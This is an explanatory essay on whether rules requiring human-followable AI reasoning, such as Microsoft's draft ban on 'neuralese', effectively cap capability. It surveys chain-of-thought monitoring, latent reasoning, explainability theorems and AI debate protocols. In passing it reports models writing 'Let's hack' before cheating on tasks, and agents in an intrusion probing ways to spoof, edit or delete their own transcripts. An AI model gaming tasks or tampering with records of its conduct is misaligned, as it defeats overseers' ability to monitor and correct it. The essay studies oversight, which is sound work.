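# Whether requiring AI reasoning that humans can follow amounts to a cap on AI capability

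## What a legibility requirement asks for, and what would make it a cap

A legibility requirement is a rule or commitment that lets developers build, use or sell an AI system only if people can follow how the system reaches its results. Several companies and researchers now propose such rules for the most advanced systems, mainly for oversight. A person who can read how a system arrived at a plan has a chance of stopping a bad plan before the system acts on it. People disagree about whether such a rule would limit capability. Developers may be able to get everything they want from systems that people can follow, provided they spend more. But if the strongest systems reason in ways nobody can follow, the rule would exclude them and so limit capability, even though it sets no explicit limit.

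Microsoft AI, which builds Microsoft's own models, published a draft requirement of this kind on 14 September 2026. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, models must keep their reasoning visible and must not obscure their communication (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft specifically prohibits Microsoft's models from using "neuralese" to reason or to communicate with other AI systems (Scribner, 2026, *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*). Neuralese is the informal name for reasoning or messages that stay in a system's internal numbers and never become words. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, quotes the thought behind the draft: "if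 humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

Three months later, in December, Microsoft published *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy report that includes a related condition on autonomy. As Baronchelli summarises it, developers should be able to monitor advanced agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, before giving them more autonomy in research and development. This condition is looser than the clause in the code. It would let a company build a model that reasons in neuralese, which the code forbids, as long as the company withheld autonomy from the model. That might still slow progress a good deal if autonomous agents drive progress.

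### Written reasoning, and why it may not last

Both documents assume that there is some reasoning to read, and for most current systems there is. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes a token, which is fed in at the bottom for the next pass. The text a model writes for its own use while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. The model has to use it for any calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out in one pass.

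*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, proposes that automated monitors read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. For example, models that were about to cheat on a task have written "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues think current systems have an "externalized reasoning property": for hard enough tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there.

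The architecture guarantees only half of that property. It ensures that some of the reasoning passes through the tokens, but not that the tokens mean what an English reader takes them to mean. For the second half, the paper relies on the fact that models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words much as people do. The paper also distinguishes the necessity of writing reasoning down from the propensity to do so. On an easy task, a model may write out steps it didn't need to, and a monitor that reads those steps depends on a tendency that further training could remove.

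"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls readable reasoning fragile because changes in how models are trained and built could undermine it. Much of the training of reasoning models now rewards correct final answers, whether or not the reasoning is in good English, so the writing may drift as developers do more of it. Developers may also train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and the text may then reflect less faithfully how the model reached its decision. Training a model to give polished answers can also change its reasoning unintentionally, because the same weights produce both. New architectures may let a model reason at length without any text.

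That last possibility is latent reasoning, in which a model reasons through multiple steps in its internal numbers and never writes them out. The model feeds those numbers directly back into itself instead of first converting them into a word. Scribner notes that researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that models could reason this way. The method is attractive because a single word holds much less information than the long list of numbers behind it. The worry is less hypothetical now that the press has reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model reduces how much of its thinking it reveals.

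A ban on latent reasoning alone would address new architectures but not drift or training pressure. Microsoft seems to want more than that. According to Baronchelli, the company uses "neuralese" to mean reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them, which would include garbled text. Even this definition may be too narrow, because an outsider could read every word that agents exchange and still not know what they are referring to. In Baronchelli's experiments, groups of ten agents had to name six objects with no distinguishing features, and some groups settled on ordinary words such as "red" and "green", although the objects had no colour. Late in the game, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different groups.

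Overseers therefore care about more than readable text. They care about monitorability, which is how well they can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its written reasoning and its actions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that chain-of-thought monitoring can fail. The text may omit information the overseer needs, it may contain that information in a form the overseer cannot understand, or it may be clear and the overseer may still draw the wrong conclusion. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly separates legibility, which is whether a reader can understand the text, from coverage, which is how much of the relevant reasoning the text contains. A rule that tested only legibility would pass a model that wrote clear text but did its important reasoning outside that text. Microsoft's December report partly addresses this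 by also asking for evidence of agents' conduct that does not come from the agents. It cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where agents looked into ways to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They did not propose a legibility requirement. They allowed that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large gain in alignment, and warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could get in the way of better safety methods. Microsoft's draft goes further than their position paper by making legibility a condition of building a model.

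Frontier models have also become able to do more without a chain of thought since 2025, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges that this already casts doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. But in its experiments, training aimed at monitorability improved it, both in models where it had degraded and in models where it had not. How well the gains survive further training is an open question. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions the option of training a second model to translate the first one's reasoning into readable text. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.) Such a translator might satisfy Microsoft's December condition, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy a clause that forbids neuralese outright.

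### Following a result and checking it

Suppose a system reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97. The result is checkable, meaning that a person can confirm it without understanding how the system found it, in this case by multiplying the two numbers. Now suppose the system adds that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², and that a² − b² always equals (a − b) × (a + b), which here gives (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The reasoning is then also followable, meaning that a competent person can understand each step, given reasonable time and tools.

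Reasoning can also be easy to follow when nobody can yet check its conclusion. An adviser's argument for buying one company rather than another may be clear at every step, even though nobody can confirm today that the purchase will make money.

A legibility requirement asks for reasoning that humans can follow, which is much stricter than asking for results that humans can check. A system could factor numbers by a method nobody understands and still pass every check on its answers. If we can check a system's results, they may be useful to us even when no human can follow its reasoning.

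### Cost, delay and two kinds of ceiling

A legibility requirement can affect capability in four ways. Developers may need more computation to reach the same capability, or they may reach it later. The requirement may also create a moving ceiling, a level that legible systems cannot pass for now, however much developers spend, but that rises as human readers, explanation methods and interpretability tools (instruments for reading a model's internal numbers) improve. Or it may create a fixed ceiling, a level that legible systems will never pass.

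In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, one design reasons latently and the other is legible. The legible one needs *k* times as much computation to reach the same score on some test.

| Score | Latent design | Legible design | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 unit | 2 units | 2 |
| 80 | 10 units | 50 units | 5 |
| 90 | 100 units | 10,000 units | 100 |
| 95 | 300 units | no amount is enough | no finite value |

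Suppose also that the largest data centre can supply 1,000 units today, and that the supply doubles every year. At a score of 80, the legible design needs five times as much computation as the latent one, but the data centre can already supply it, so the requirement causes no delay. At 90, the data centre can supply enough for the latent design now, but the legible one needs ten times the current supply. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so the requirement delays that score by a little over three years.

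Suppose the legible design levels off at 93 however much its developer spends. The requirement sets a ceiling only in a case like this, where no finite *k* is enough to reach 95. Whether the ceiling can move depends on why the design levels off. If readers lose the thread of very long arguments, a better method of explanation might raise the level to 96 next year, and the developer could then reach 95 by spending enough. If no improvement in readers or tools could ever raise it past some level, the ceiling is fixed. Even a ceiling that rises every year can fall further behind what unrestricted systems do.

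The line between cost and delay is less firm than the definitions suggest, because for the most capable systems nearly any cost is also a delay. A developer at the frontier is probably using most of the computation it can get, so to use *k* times more it has to wait for the supply to grow. In the example, if the latent design already took up the whole supply, a *k* of 2 would mean a wait of one year, and a *k* of 100 would mean a wait of between six and seven years.

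For business purposes, a large enough *k* seems as good as a ceiling. A *k* of one trillion is finite, but in the example it means a wait of some forty years, which a company planning its next model could hardly tell from a prohibition. The strict definition is still worth keeping, because the two claims need different support. Large values of *k* are enough to show that a requirement causes a crippling delay, but to show that it sets a ceiling, one has to show that something is impossible.

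If a requirement creates either kind of ceiling, it is a de facto cap, meaning that it limits capability in effect without stating a limit. If it only delays progress, it amounts to a soft pause, a slowdown caused by conditions developers must meet rather than by an outright ban. In both cases, the rule limits only the developers it binds. Microsoft's code covers Microsoft's own models, so even a fixed ceiling in it would cap that company but not its competitors. A law with the same wording would also cap any competitors it covered.

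### What "disguised" can mean

Calling a legibility requirement a disguised cap, or a disguised pause, can mean three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. They may mean only that the rule has the effect of a cap, whatever anyone intended. They may also mean that the people who wrote the rule intend that effect, or that they intend it and are hiding their intention.

A legibility requirement can cap capability unintentionally, or be intended as a cap and fail to act as one. Engineers who care only about oversight might write a rule that turns out to exclude the best systems. Campaigners who want AI to slow down might back the same rule and then watch developers bring *k* down to 1.1. Testing for the effect means measuring *k* and finding out whether it stays finite. A useful test of intention is how the rule's supporters would react to a tool that let humans follow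 the strongest latent reasoner. Those who wanted oversight would welcome it, while those who wanted a limit would look for another condition to impose. A charge of concealment also requires some sign that the people who wrote the rule give one reason in public and act on another.

That charge looks weak against Microsoft. Gibson reports that the draft code puts predictable safety and control ahead of achieving all-purpose superintelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, has accepted that the company may lose some capability as a result. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft came out while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development, and that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing". The December report then proposed, under a separate heading, legal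 limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. A company that openly asks for limits has little to gain from disguising one as a legibility requirement. Microsoft may well intend some loss of capability, or at least tolerate it, but whether its rule would cap anything depends on *k*, which Microsoft's intentions don't affect.

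## The case that the requirement must exclude the most capable systems

Four arguments are meant to show that, past some level of capability, a followable system can't match an unrestricted one, however much is spent on it. One starts from the difficulty of predicting a cleverer opponent, another from the advantage rivals gain from knowledge people can't get at, a third from the impossibility of compressing a large system into a short explanation, and the fourth from what a learner loses when somebody narrows its choices. A further argument, about the limits of the human mind, overlaps with the one about compression.

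### Predicting a stronger system

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, developed a principle from this. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one, at least in domains too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself.

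Except in games like noughts and crosses, where people already play perfectly, a rule that allowed only systems whose moves people can foresee would exclude any system that plays better than people do. But a legibility requirement means people must be able to follow how a system reached a decision, which can take much less ability than foreseeing the decision. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and justifies the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve. A club player who would never have found the sacrifice can play through the lines and see that it works. Yampolskiy also distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability.

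People who can't predict a system's moves may still know a good deal about it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, and that one can be surer of a game's outcome than of any particular move. In a comment under the entry on Vinge's principle, a reader objects that a person with enough paper and time could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by hand. The principle must therefore concern what people can predict in a limited time and without a machine's help. Even someone who did all that arithmetic might not know why the moves were good.

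A stronger version of the argument concerns strategies that people would not recognise even if they saw them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A companion entry, *strong uncontainability*, gives the example of showing an air conditioner's blueprint to somebody from the tenth century. This person understands the problem of a hot house, but would not expect the machine to solve it until they had learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

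Here a legibility requirement would cap capability, at least until somebody had taught the physics, which would raise the cap. The same entry asks whether there might be useful domains that people couldn't understand even after an explanation, as a chimpanzee couldn't understand an air conditioner. If so, the cap would be fixed. The entry's historical example doesn't support that possibility very well, because people in the tenth century had much the same brains as people in the twentieth, and their descendants learned thermodynamics.

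### Competing with systems that use everything they know

People may be unable to extract knowledge from an AI system even when they could understand it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in 2020. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates it with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary observations. The model accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead, but the people still have no theory of motion.

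Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. Alice's next words are accessible because we can wait and hear them, but her thoughts may not be, even though a model that predicts her words well probably represents her thoughts somewhere. Asking the model about them may not help. Its trainers can reward only answers that look right to them, so it may learn to give answers they find convincing, even if they don't match its representation of her thoughts.

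The competitive part of the argument starts with a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on easily measured numbers. Such a company would let its code become unmaintainable and lose its customers' goodwill, because neither problem shows up in the numbers until it is too late. Christiano expects that people who can use only accessible information will, in a similar way, lose to AI systems that can also use inaccessible information. Much inaccessible information resembles intuition. An experienced programmer may feel sure that some code will be hard to maintain but have no better reason to give than long experience and a good record. A strict legibility requirement would stop an AI system from acting on such knowledge, however good the system's record was.

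This is the most persuasive of the four arguments about what would happen in practice. Much human expertise is hard to put into words, and there is no obvious reason why machine expertise should be easier. But the argument doesn't establish a fixed ceiling, because people may be able to understand information even when it is hard to get out of a model. Anyone can follow the sentence "Alice thinks you are lying." The difficulty is getting a model to report it honestly, which is a problem of method. Christiano lists several possible approaches but admits that none offers an obvious way forward. In the real world, people eventually found the laws behind the motions of the planets.

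A rule that bound everyone would also remove the threat of losing to an unrestricted rival, but everyone's systems would still be weaker than they could have been.

### Compressing a system into an explanation

Shrisha Rao tries to state the claim mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is a second function *g* that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to interpret. Rao measures simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*g*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g*. Rao counts *g* as interpretable if *K*(*g*) is at most some limit *b*.

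Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is that if *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* could not be more complex than *g*.

Counting gives a feel for how severe the limit is. Take a system that reads three yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant and answers yes or no. There are eight possible applicants, so eight bits record everything the system does, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. Now allow explanations of at most five bits. There is one explanation of zero bits, there are two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on:

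1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63

Each explanation describes at most one table, so at most 63 tables have an exact explanation and at least 193 have none, whatever language the explanations use. A limit of seven bits allows 255 explanations, one fewer than the number of tables.

The choice of language does affect which tables have short explanations. In a sensible language, these would be the tables people find natural, such as "approve anyone with a steady income". Counting shows that most possible tables have no short explanation, but the tables worth building may still have one.

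Rao argues from the theorem that regulators face a "trilemma" in which they must restrict AI capability, tolerate more than negligible error in explanations, or relax what they mean by human-interpretable. If this held for a legibility requirement, a regulator that insisted on accurate, readable explanations would have to cap capability.

In the proof, Rao assumes that capability brings complexity, reasoning that a model with unrestricted capabilities can be arbitrarily complex and will therefore exceed what people can interpret. But a program could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play to the end. Although it would need an impractical amount of time, its code would fit on a few pages, so its Kolmogorov complexity would be tiny.

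Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) partly fills this gap by proving that a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to *n* bits can generate must have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. For any predictor, there is a program that outputs the opposite of its prediction at each step. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, yet the predictor gets every bit of its output wrong. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a very general predictor has to be complex.

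That result connects capability with complexity, but it concerns a predictor that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences designed to defeat it. The connection does not hold for narrower tasks. Legg also shows that a trivial predictor, which always guesses zero, can learn some sequences of enormous complexity.

Rao's step from "some error" to "too much error" is weaker still. Rao states in the proof of the trilemma that the error becomes non-negligible as a system outgrows its explanation. But the proof bounds the error only by the smallest difference that changing a single output could make, and that bound doesn't grow as the gap between the system and its explanation widens. For a system that answers yes or no, the worst-case error reaches its maximum as soon as one answer is wrong, whether there are eight possible inputs or a trillion. Yet an explanation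 that fails once in a trillion cases may be good enough for most purposes.

A legibility requirement may not need a short explanation of the whole system at all. Someone who follows why 8,051 is 83 times 97 has not explained how the calculator would treat every other number. Rao considers something close to this under the name of local explanation, in which *g* has to match *f* only near one input. For systems whose outputs change smoothly, the difference is huge. With ten inputs, and ten steps of precision for each, Rao's method of explaining the whole system needs roughly ten billion pieces, while a small enough neighbourhood needs only one. (Rao claims that local explanations stay short in larger neighbourhoods too, but the proof there seems to leave out the cost of storing a value for each piece.)

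This one-piece explanation also exposes a problem with the definition. It amounts to "applicants very like this one get a no", which matches the system perfectly within its neighbourhood but gives no reason for the refusal. Rao's theory is about imitating a system's outputs, whereas a person following its reasoning wants to know how it produced a particular output, and neither kind of account can replace the other.

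A later paper on the same theme, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), proves that four conditions cannot all hold, among them good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. The paper defines a completely faithful explanation as one that describes everything the system does and distinguishes it from every other system. It recommends an option that the earlier work also leaves open, which is to give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for a given application.

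*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) objects that Rao shows only a trade-off. It argues for the stronger claim in its title by comparing language models with expert systems, which are programs built from explicit rules. The comparison has some force, because decades of writing rules by hand never produced anything like a modern language model. But people who can't write down the rules for every case in advance may still be able to follow a single case afterwards, just as someone who can't predict Deep Blue's moves may still be able to follow its queen sacrifice.

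### Narrowing what a learner may choose

Part of the case is that under any rule that forbids some designs, the best permitted design cannot beat the best design overall. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) build on this observation in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They avoid defining interpretability and assume only that somebody can sort the models a learner might choose into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. Enforcing interpretability then means making the learner choose from the interpretable ones.

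A model's error, in this framework, has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the further loss that comes from choosing a model on limited data, since the one that looks best in training may not be the best on new cases. Shrinking the set can never reduce approximation error. It can reduce estimation error, because a learner with fewer options has fewer ways to be misled by accidents in its data. Some invented percentages show how the balance can shift:

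| Training data | Permitted models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | All | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Little | Interpretable only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Plenty | All | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Plenty | Interpretable only | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

The restriction improves accuracy by three points when there is little data but lowers it by two when there is plenty. If the best interpretable model had been as accurate as the best model overall, the restriction would not have lowered accuracy even with plenty of data.

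For the kind of learning that Dziugaite and colleagues analyse, the standard bound on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*). Here *m* is the number of training examples, and *d* measures how flexible the set of models is, defined as the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. Once *m* far exceeds *d*, only the difference in approximation error remains. Developers of leading language models train on enormous amounts of text, but their models are also enormously flexible, so the formula doesn't settle whether they would gain much from a smaller set.

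The most important question, then, is whether people can interpret any of the accurate models. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as existing only when they can't. There is good evidence that they often can. The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models perform about equally well on the same problem, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that where the effect is large, some of those models will be simple. Experiments on tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns, such as credit histories) have repeatedly found no loss of accuracy from using interpretable models.

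It is doubtful how far this applies to the most capable systems. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise. If chance partly determines who repays a loan, no model can predict repayment perfectly, and many models come about equally close to the best achievable accuracy. The paper warns that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise. Mathematics, chess and much of programming have little noise, and AI developers are pushing hardest in these areas. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies the idea to language models. Its method fixes in advance which concepts a network has and how to trace an output back to them. It then relies on many equally good networks existing, so that training can find one that meets these constraints.

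Restriction can also make a good model harder to find, even when the permitted set contains one. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, such as "refuse if the applicant has no income and no savings, or has defaulted before, or is under 18". Such rules are easy to read, but no efficient method can reliably learn them from examples and state them in that form unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists doubt. The task becomes feasible if the learner may instead give its answer as a long list of conditions, each combining three simple facts. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there are up to eight million such conditions to consider, and few people would call the resulting list interpretable.

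In this example, the extra computation that legibility requires grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. The multiplier *k* has no upper limit as problems get larger, but it is finite for any given problem because a learner with enough time could try every readable rule.

Dziugaite and colleagues classify whole models as interpretable or not. They do not consider judging interpretability one prediction at a time, which a legibility requirement may involve. Under their framework, a model whose reasoning people can follow in 99 cases out of 100 must be classed as one or the other, although a rule could instead permit its use in those 99 cases.

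### Explanations too long or too deep for anyone

Yampolskiy argues that superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any human, will make some decisions that are unexplainable, in that no explanation could be both wholly accurate and comprehensible. He makes the related claim that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any wholly accurate explanation. An AI could try to make only decisions that it can explain, but he argues that it would then not make the best ones. If he is right, a legibility requirement must reduce capability.

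Yampolskiy's argument rests partly on the same kind of counting as before. Some strings of digits have no shorter description, and he infers that some decisions have no shorter explanation. As with the loan tables, nothing shows that the best decisions are among them. The argument also depends heavily on requiring explanations to be completely accurate. In his example, a lender's system weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. An explanation that cites the two most important is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, but a loan officer might reasonably be satisfied with one that cites ten.

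Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given system of axioms. If explanations are like proofs, some correct decisions will have no explanation. But a machine can't prove such statements either, so a system exempt from the requirement would gain no advantage from this limit. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives a similar limit for AI systems and concludes that there are truths they will never be able to prove, much as there are for humans.

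The better argument starts from Yampolskiy's observation that an explanation may be too long for anyone to survey. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through about 1.5 billion words in fifty years. For some short theorems, even the shortest proof is far longer than that. If a formula could give a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to the limit. Logicians have shown that no procedure can decide this for arithmetic, so no such formula exists, and some short theorems must have proofs longer than any formula of this kind would allow.

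A machine that can work through a proof a thousand times longer than a human could read in a lifetime can establish some things that no human could follow step by step. Stephen Wolfram makes a similar argument from computational irreducibility, as reported in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. A process is irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to run every step. Each step may be easy to follow, but there may be too many for a person to get through. Wolfram argues that if people confine machine learning to what they can understand, it loses the power of such processes.

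Better teaching would not remove this limit for a person who has to follow every step. But the limit would not apply if the rule accepted an understanding of the method in place of every step, or if people could settle a long argument by following only part of it, as supporters of debate between AI systems hope. A shorter proof may also exist in a stronger system of axioms.

Yampolskiy's remaining argument is that some ideas may be too deep for any person to understand, however short the explanation. Yampolskiy grants that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than creating it, but thinks that the smartest human could do neither for some ideas. This may be true, but the support for it is an extrapolation from IQ scores and from the trouble adults have explaining things to small children, whose ability to understand improves as they grow up.

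### Fixed ceilings, moving ceilings and costs

Of these arguments, only the one about length sets a fixed ceiling on capability, and it does so under a strict rule that one person must follow every step. Rao's complexity gap is also permanent, since no tool could close it, but it limits short descriptions of whole systems. It would cap capability if a rule required an error-free description of that kind, and Vinge's principle would do so if a rule required people to predict a system's decisions in advance. Neither argument caps a system whose decisions people only need to follow one at a time.

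Christiano's argument and the air conditioner example both suggest that the cap on capability can rise. What people can extract from a model or understand depends on their methods and education, which can improve.

In Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy's model, the requirement may or may not impose a ceiling. If the best interpretable model is worse than the best model overall, more data will not close the gap, so there is a ceiling for as long as the set of interpretable models stays the same. The set grows when readers or their tools improve, and the ceiling can then rise. If an equally good interpretable model exists, the requirement can only add the work of finding it, which may be none for a table of credit histories and prohibitive for the three-part rules.

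It is therefore hard to justify the claim that a rule about individual decisions must exclude the most capable systems. That claim needs an example of a worthwhile capability that depends on decisions nobody could follow, even with good tools and patient teaching, and none of the theorems provides one. There is a much stronger case, based mainly on Christiano's informal argument, that such a rule would hold back the most capable systems for some time.

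## The case that the requirement adds cost but sets no ceiling

People who think a legibility requirement only adds cost can start by noting that some answers are much easier to check than to find. One multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but finding those factors by hand means dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn until you reach 83, the twenty-third prime and the first that goes in exactly. The gap grows as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

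A system can be far better than people at finding answers, and people can still judge those answers. The argument for an answer can also be much shorter than the search that led to it, because it leaves out the dead ends. On this view, the requirement adds only the work of writing the argument up well.

Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Much of what people want from advanced AI, such as a business strategy or a research programme, also looks harder to check than to propose. For these tasks, the case against a ceiling depends on methods that let a weak judge assess a stronger reasoner.

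### How a weak judge can assess a stronger reasoner

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier should nearly always accept a true claim from an honest prover, and nearly always reject a false one, whatever the prover says. Suppose the prover claims that a table *C* is the product of two other tables, *A* and *B*, each with a thousand rows and columns. Computing the product by the school method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones, multiply *B* by *r*, multiply *A* by the result, and check whether the answer equals *C* times *r*. This takes three million multiplications. A wrong *C* passes this test at most half the time, so the chance that it passes twenty tests with fresh lists is less than one in a million.

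Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can check far harder claims in this way, including some that would take exponentially long to work out. But the theorem applies only to questions stated in exact mathematical form, and it fails when the answer depends on a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover is still enough if the answer stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong, or if the black box has a particular algebraic structure.

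The other remedy is to add a second prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to win. One of its examples is counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose one system, Alice, says there are seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her opponent, Bob, knows the second count is wrong, so he picks that half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second group. She then says there is one prime among 12 and 13 and another among 14 and 15. Bob picks 14 and 15, and Alice must name the prime. She says 15, the judge divides it by 3, and Alice loses. For the primes below a billion, the game takes about thirty rounds, and the judge still does only some addition and one test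 at the end.

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve using a reasonable amount of memory, however long it would take. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets a simple step wrong. For real systems, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether that is true.

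The judge's share of the work in a debate can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with two debaters, both assumed to be all-powerful. One writes down the result of every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads only the pointer and the three values involved, which comes to log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a computation of *s* steps, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps.

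*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater writes out a complete argument, the other may object to a step, and the judge rules on that step alone. The honest debater needs little more computation than the argument requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If human judgements are consistent, the number needed stays constant however long the argument gets.

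Human judgements are often fuzzy, so a second version has the first debater predict how people would judge each step. The debater might leave a study of caffeine and learning out of a review, predicting that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, the judge asks raters and checks whether the share is close to three-quarters. The number of ratings grows with *K*², where *K* measures how far small shifts in people's judgements can move the final answer. Even a constant number of ratings can be large, since with *K* = 1 the protocol's formula calls for about twenty million ratings of the disputed step.

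Both versions of the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require that a careful human with enough time could have checked the whole written argument. They acknowledge that very powerful systems may do computations for which no such argument of manageable length exists, and they leave that case open. The theorem shows that checking a followable argument can take little work. It doesn't show that every good answer has such an argument, and people who expect a ceiling deny that every good answer does.

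### When nobody can find the flaw

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even where a suitable argument exists, it may be too long for an AI to write out in a form that humans can judge. The debaters then have to work with large claims and break down only the ones they dispute, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a liar could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. For example, suppose Alice claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges of numbers. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that she is wrong, but her opponent Bob can't say which range contains a factor without an impossibly long search.

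*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the lie. He gives a probability to each subclaim made by Alice, the prover, who must pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges one small question. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a probability of 90%, and Alice gains little by challenging any of them.

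Under the theorem, an honest Alice can expect to profit if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A dishonest Alice can't profit on average, even from an unstable argument, against a Bob with somewhat more computing power. How much more he needs depends heavily on the number of subclaims per round, *q*, because his work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion at ten subclaims. A revision in July 2026 corrected an earlier definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem.

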